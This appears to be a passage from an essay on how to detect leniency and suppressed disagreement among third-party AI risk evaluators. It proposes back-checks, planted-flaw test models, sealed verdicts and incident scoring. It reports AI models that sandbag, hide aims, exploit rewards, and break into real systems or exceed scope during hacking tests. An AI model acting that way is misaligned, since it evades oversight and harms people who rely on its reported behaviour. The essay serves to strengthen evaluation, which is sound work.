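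Anthropic's reason is plausible, because details of how a company speeds up its research could help competitors do the same. But readers can't fully weigh METR's reasoning against Anthropic's on whether the company had crossed its warning threshold, so they can't easily tell which side of the disagreement is too lenient.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, partly so that outsiders can assess them. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, reasons that this would make it much harder for companies to get away with hiring overly friendly evaluators. That seems right, and it would also help expose evaluators who merely copy each other, since they would have no evidence of their own for the verdicts they copied. Cotra acknowledges that redactions and limited staff time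 make complete transparency impossible. METR's report on the Hugging Face incident, for example, described its methods but did not include its prompts or code.

An evaluator can also hold back criticism without a formal redaction. In its first Frontier Risk Report, METR left out some unflattering claims and avoided comparing the companies. It mentioned redactions only when it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it did not disclose that companies had removed several interesting details that supported its key claims.

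These choices make the report a poor source for counting disagreements. If METR left out ten minor criticisms of one company and none of another, the two would look more alike in the report than METR privately thinks they are. METR would presumably say that companies might not have taken part on stricter terms. Its openness about these choices also makes the report easier to interpret. METR thinks future assessments should have clearer standards for what the assessor and the public get to see.

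Comparing METR's reviews before and after the terms changed gives a rough check on how much disagreement went unreported earlier. In the spring of 2026, when Anthropic could veto the reviews, METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion each time. In November, when Anthropic had no veto, METR still agreed that the risk was low but thought Anthropic had plausibly crossed its warning threshold. METR may have felt freer to disagree, but it also had far more access in November, and Anthropic's models had improved, so it is hard to say how much the terms mattered.

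### Evaluators' common ties

Evaluators with the same friends, funders and beliefs may reach similar verdicts without colluding. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some White House officials and AI executives consider existing evaluation groups too close to the leading companies. Critics have pointed to some METR staff members' ties to AI companies and to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. An Anthropic employee had recently joined METR. The Hugging Face incident involved an OpenAI agent, and one of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation.

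A METR spokesperson replied that Christiano had joined the board after the investigation ended. METR also says it takes no funding from the leading developers. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people who have worked at the leading companies are well suited to evaluating models. This argument has some merit, because few people elsewhere have experience training such models. That shortage explains the ties, but it doesn't make the resulting verdicts any more independent.

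Gyges (2026) makes a much harsher case, answering "No" to the question in the title, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to step aside. Gyges also objects that METR accepts free use of models that companies normally sell, and that it received $10 million from a RAND Corporation programme. Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic, funded the programme.

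Gyges suspects that the grant money was always likely to end up at METR, but admits he has no proof. The social ties are harder to dismiss because METR disclosed them, but they are evidence of a possible conflict of interest between METR and the companies, not of coordination between METR and another evaluator.

Shared ties wouldn't necessarily make evaluators lenient. Friendships with a developer's staff might make their verdicts kinder, while a shared belief that AI could cause a catastrophe might make them harsher. Evaluators who had both in common would tend to agree with each other, but outsiders couldn't predict from the ties alone whether they would be lenient or harsh.

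Adding evaluators from other circles would help test this. Anthropic is also working with Accenture, a consulting firm, and Curi notes that the defence contractor Booz Allen already evaluates AI systems for clients. If such firms answered the same questions as METR and agreed with it about as often as METR's closer peers did, the ties would matter less. But consulting firms may want business from AI companies, so they could have their own conflicts of interest.

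There is no public evidence that AI evaluators have colluded. Nobody appears to have tested for it properly, and the data to do so don't exist, because a test would need dozens of claims that at least two evaluators had judged separately. The evidence for suppressed disagreement is much stronger. METR has said that it left out unflattering claims, and developers have removed evidence from its reports and held vetoes over other reports. If published verdicts agree surprisingly well, it therefore makes sense to ask what the evaluators had to leave out before suspecting collusion.

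## Adding checks whose answer is known

Comparing evaluators shows only how strict each is relative to the others. A few checks against a known answer can show whether any of them is lenient. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues used such checks in a two-year experiment on pollution auditors in Gujarat, India (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

### The Gujarat experiment

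Gujarat requires many polluting factories to submit a yearly audit, with pollution readings from three visits. Under the usual arrangement, each plant chose and paid its auditor. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, although a full audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported.

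The experiment covered all 473 plants in two industrial regions that were subject to this kind of audit. Duflo and colleagues randomly chose about half of them for a new arrangement:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. These were *back-checks*, second measurements of something an evaluator has already reported on.
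- In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the engineers also back-checked some plants under the usual arrangement, whose auditors had not been warned of possible back-checks. These auditors had reported 93% of plants as within the legal limit for airborne particles, most only just within it. The back-checks found 59% over the limit.

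Across all pollutants, the auditors' readings were 0.30 standard deviations below the back-checks. Auditors reported about 85% of readings as within the limit, but the back-checks found that only 56% were, so the auditors passed roughly two-thirds of the readings they should have failed. A second auditor from the same market would probably have passed most of those too, so comparing the two auditors would have revealed very little.

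The new arrangement cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. By the calculation above, auditors now passed only about one in seven of the readings they should have failed. Audit firms that worked under both arrangements at the same time reported higher pollution under the new one, so the improvement didn't depend on attracting more honest auditors.

About six months after the last audit visits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new arrangement. Nearly all of the reduction came from the worst polluters, whose electricity the regulator was most likely to cut off. The share of readings within the limit barely changed.

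Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that the pay helped, but they hadn't randomised when it started. They also argue that the changes reinforce one another. Back-checks alone would do little, for example, if a plant could still hire an auditor with a reputation for leniency.

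### What carries over to AI

The changes to hiring and payment would be the easiest to copy. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes a common fund that would choose and pay the assessors. Each leading company would contribute perhaps 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard terms of engagement, so that companies can't shop around for a favourable auditor.

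Neither proposal goes as far as assigning evaluators at random. A fund that picks evaluators by judgement could have its own favourites. A lottery would prevent that and make the client comparison easier to interpret, but it would match skills less well, since a hacking expert might draw a biology assessment. Drawing lots only among qualified evaluators would reduce that problem, though for some risks there may be only one or two to choose from.

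A central fund would also leave evaluators dependent on developers for access, which is probably the more serious problem for an unpaid evaluator like METR.

Back-checks are also less likely to catch leniency when there are fewer audits. If an auditor files five lenient reports in a year and each has a 20% chance of a back-check, there is a 33% chance (0.8⁵) that nobody checks any of them. Gujarat had hundreds of plants, so back-checks were very likely to reveal leniency among auditors as a group. An AI evaluator may publish only a few reports a year, so it would make more sense to check a sample of claims within every report.

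The biggest difference is what a back-check can measure. In Gujarat, the auditor and the engineers measured the concentration of the same pollutant at the same outlet, and the law limited that concentration. No instrument measures the chance that a model will cause a catastrophe. A second evaluator can rerun a hacking test and confirm the score, but the test may still be a poor guide to the danger.

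Back-checks are better suited to the facts behind a verdict. An inspector could check whether a safety filter was running on every platform, whether everyone had answered a staff survey, or whether the reported scores matched the logs. Anthropic has made mistakes about the first two, as earlier sections described. Checking 20 randomly chosen facts in each report would show how often an evaluator gets facts wrong, and whether the errors usually make the model look safer. It would not catch an evaluator who reports every fact correctly but draws too reassuring a conclusion.

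Better audits may also change AI developers' behaviour less than they changed the behaviour of the plants in Gujarat. The Gujarat regulator imposed real penalties, whereas the White House accord relies on self-regulation.

### Models with a planted flaw

Testing an evaluator's conclusions requires a *reference case*, a test case whose correct verdict is known to its creator but not to the evaluator. Researchers can make one by training a model to have a hidden flaw. They call this model a "model organism", after the animals that biologists study in place of humans.

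*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a 2025 experiment by Marks and colleagues, three of four teams detected the hidden aim of a model trained to exploit flaws in how it was rewarded.

Sheshadri and colleagues then built a much larger set of 56 models. Each had one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests, and most were trained well enough that they rarely admitted it. An AI investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour. At least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs, which rose to 58% with the best of the extra tools the team tried. The investigator was a fairly small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, so a stronger one might do better.

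All 56 models had a flaw, so the results don't measure how often the investigator would have accused a sound one. An evaluator that failed every model would catch every planted flaw but be useless. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) addressed this by including harmless models as decoys. One team at the UK AI Security Institute and its partners prepared two models that hid some of their ability and three decoys with odd habits. A second team, which wasn't told which models were decoys, caught one of the two flawed models, missed the other, and wrongly accused all three decoys. With more methods available, it classified two of the five correctly. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that five models are too few to give a reliable detection rate.

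### Estimating a false-pass rate from 20 models

Suppose a testing body gives an evaluator 40 models in random order. Twenty have a planted flaw that should make them fail under the evaluator's own standard, and 20 are sound. The results are:

| | Passed | Failed | Error rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **20 flawed models** | 6 | 14 | 30% false passes | 12% to 54% |
| **20 sound models** | 18 | 2 | 10% false failures | 1% to 32% |

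The evaluator might miss anywhere from about one in eight flawed models to more than half of them. If it were tested on 80 flawed models and passed the same share, that range would narrow to roughly 20% to 41%. Even a perfect result on 20 flawed models would leave a good deal of doubt, because an evaluator that misses 14% of flawed models would still catch all 20 about 5% of the time.

This evaluator clearly misses serious flaws, but the test doesn't establish that it is lenient. It made six errors in the models' favour and two against them. If its errors were equally likely to go either way, a split at least that uneven would occur about 29% of the time. Some of the flaws may also have left no sign for a careful evaluator to find. The testing body should therefore read the evaluator's logs for the six models it passed. If a log contains clear signs of the flaw, the evaluator passed that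 model against the evidence. Otherwise, its methods may have been too weak.

Known answers are especially useful when combined with ordinary comparisons between evaluators. Suppose evaluators A and B grade the safety of a model's behaviour in the same 300 transcripts on a 10-point scale, and A's grades average two points higher. Experts have already settled the correct grades for ten other transcripts, and B grades these half a point too high on average. A's grades are then about 2.5 points too high on average, even though A never saw the ten transcripts. If B's errors have a standard deviation of about one point, ten transcripts are enough to estimate B's average error to within roughly 0.6 points.

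The ten transcripts also expose the half-point error that A and B share. The calculation assumes that B grades the ten the same way it grades the rest, so B must not be able to recognise them.

Disguising a whole model is much harder. An evaluator expecting a leading developer's newest model would soon notice if it received a small research model instead. The developer could plant a flaw in a copy of its real model, but this would take staff time, create a dangerous copy that might leak, and let the developer tip off an evaluator it wanted to make look good. Mixing transcripts with known answers into a real batch takes less work and is easier to hide, but it tests only the grading.

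Someone independent would have to create the reference cases and keep the answers secret. Brundage and colleagues recommend creating an "auditor of auditors", a nonprofit modelled on the body that oversees the auditors of US public companies. The nonprofit could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and it seems well suited to managing the reference cases.

### Are planted flaws too easy to find?

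Researchers usually plant a flaw by giving a finished model a little extra training on one subject, whereas a natural flaw may develop gradually during ordinary training. An evaluator could be good at finding planted flaws but poor at finding natural ones.

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) provides good evidence for this concern. It compared the internal activity of 33 such models with that of the originals. The difference often revealed the subject of the extra training, even when the models were reading unrelated text. An AI investigator with this information was more than twice as good at identifying the general aim of the training as one that could only chat with the models. Mixing ordinary text into the extra training removed most of the traces.

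One reply is to use flaws that researchers didn't plant. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, studied Chinese models that often give false answers about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests. The models sometimes answer correctly, so they evidently have the correct information. None of the methods tested in the paper removed all the falsehoods. These models are more realistic test cases, but they cover only one kind of dishonesty, which is so well known that an evaluator would quickly guess what to look for.

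Another reply is to plant flaws more realistically. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, planted the same harmless habits, such as a preference for Italian food, in several different ways. They adjusted the training so that every version of a habit showed it about equally often. The versions still differed greatly in how easy the habit was to find, and the version closest to normal training was often among the hardest. Habits were harder still to find in models that had learned them from another model's answers. One tool for interpreting a model's internal activity identified the habit 16% of the time in these models and 41% of the time in models trained on it directly. Contrary to the earlier result, mixing in unrelated data didn't reliably make the habits harder to find. All the models were very small, so the figures may not apply to leading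 ones.

Planting a flaw clumsily can also make it harder to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) found in *How to train your model organism* that some published test models had become noticeably worse at ordinary conversation. When they used one common tool for reading a model's internal activity, the flaw tended to be easier to detect in models that had kept more of their original ability. Wang and colleagues recommend checking for this damage and reducing it by partly blending the trained model back into the original.

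Planted flaws can be easier or harder to find than natural ones, and the false-pass rate depends heavily on which models the testing body chooses. In the AuditBench study, the average success rate ranged from 22% to 51% depending on how the models were trained, although the 14 behaviours were the same. Someone who wanted an evaluator to look good could choose models whose flaws are easy to find. A testing body should use models trained in several ways and publish a separate false-pass rate for each. Missing an easy planted flaw is strong evidence of a problem with the evaluator, but finding one is much weaker evidence that the evaluator would find a natural flaw.

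### Scoring earlier verdicts against incidents

Real incidents avoid the problem of artificial flaws. In 2026, models broke into real systems during several hacking tests. These events can help check some of the claims behind earlier assessments of catastrophic risk, but not the overall verdicts.

Some claims by evaluators are easy to score. The tests behind Anthropic's four break-ins were not isolated from the internet, so any evaluator that had reported that they were cut off was wrong, whatever it had concluded about the models.

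A claim about a model's behaviour needs to include a number before it can be scored. In the UK AI Security Institute's hacking tests, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs. Suppose that evaluator A had earlier put the chance of this at 1 in 1,000 per run, and evaluator B at 1 in 20. A would have expected about 0.04 such runs and B about two. The nine observed runs would suggest that both had been too favourable, A far more so than B.

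The comparison is fair only if the estimates were for similar conditions, so an estimate for ordinary office work wouldn't count. The 43 runs used the same model and similar tasks, so they provide less evidence than 43 unrelated trials would. An incident doesn't prove that an earlier verdict was lenient, because the evaluator may have correctly judged the evidence available at the time. That defence weakens if incidents keep exceeding the same evaluator's estimates.

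Real verdicts rarely include such estimates. Evaluators could add some for smaller events, for example by estimating how often a model will exceed its permissions in the next 10,000 monitored tasks. They could then score these estimates within months.

A lack of reported incidents is much weaker evidence, because people may not notice or report them. Suppose A puts the yearly chance of a type of break-in at 10% and B puts it at 50%, but only a quarter of break-ins become public. The chance of a year with no report is 97.5% if A is right and 87.5% if B is right, so such a year favours A by a factor of only about 1.1. With perfect reporting, the factor would be 1.8. A reported break-in would favour B by five to one at either reporting rate, because poor reporting lowers the chance of a report by the same proportion under both estimates.

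Counting incidents can also penalise the developers that search for them most thoroughly. A developer that skipped the kind of transcript search Anthropic ran could have reported fewer incidents even if it had more. Anyone comparing developers, or the evaluators who passed their models, should therefore ask how each one searched.

### Protecting the evidence

Reference cases and incidents will cover only a small share of verdicts, so most of the evidence about leniency will still come from disagreement. Evaluators can keep that evidence usable by recording their views before they influence one another.

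With sealed verdicts, each evaluator sends its conclusion and reasons to a third party before seeing anyone else's. The evaluators then confer, correct their mistakes and publish both the original and corrected versions. METR's reviews of original and revised reports similarly preserve the disagreement between a developer and its reviewer.

Sealing results would cause some delay and embarrassment. In the three institutes' 2024 trial, it would have preserved a gap caused almost entirely by test settings, which a careless reader could have mistaken for a real disagreement. Sealing could also be dangerous if one evaluator found an urgent hazard and kept quiet until the others had finished. The rules would need to let evaluators report such hazards immediately and record that they had done so.

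Blind duplicate assessments are a stronger check, because neither evaluator knows that another is answering the same question. They also help catch problems that one evaluator misses. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026), taking the better of two separate human audits raised the average score for identifying planted problems from 22% to 34%.

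A duplicate assessment can double the price and take up more of the developer's time. Repeating a random fifth of assessments would add only about 20% to the total cost and provide regular comparisons. Keeping the duplicates secret may be harder than paying for them, since the field is small and evaluators often know who else is working with a developer. Having a second team check selected claims against stored logs would be cheaper and easier to conceal, but it couldn't reveal a problem that the original tests had missed.

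Disagreement is also easier to interpret when evaluators have equal access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) separates access into three parts: the model, information about it, and time. Access to the model ranges from sending it questions to inspecting its internal workings and retraining it. Time ranges from less than a week to more than 20 business days. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. If one evaluator had full access for a month while another could only question the model for five days, a difference between their verdicts would be weak evidence of leniency.

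Giving every evaluator deep access increases the risk of leaks and takes up developers' staff time. Charnock and colleagues think that companies can manage both problems with methods from other industries, such as supervised reading rooms and a dedicated contact person. That is plausible for a few trusted evaluators, but managing these problems becomes harder with more evaluators. Evaluators should also have the same right to request material, rather than all being given the same documents, because working from the same documents will add to the errors they share.

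When evaluators issue a joint report, each could state publicly which conclusions it rejects and why, as judges do in a split court decision. Readers could then see where the evaluators still disagreed after conferring. If the UK and US institutes had done this for Kimi K3, outsiders could at least have seen whether they differed.

Dissent also has drawbacks. A developer could quote whichever opinion suits it, and a government might use any disagreement as a reason to wait. Evaluators might exaggerate small differences to look independent, or protect confidential information by explaining a serious difference too vaguely for anyone to assess. They would limit these problems by briefly stating the disputed claim, each evaluator's verdict and the evidence that would change that verdict. This would also give later researchers something definite to score.
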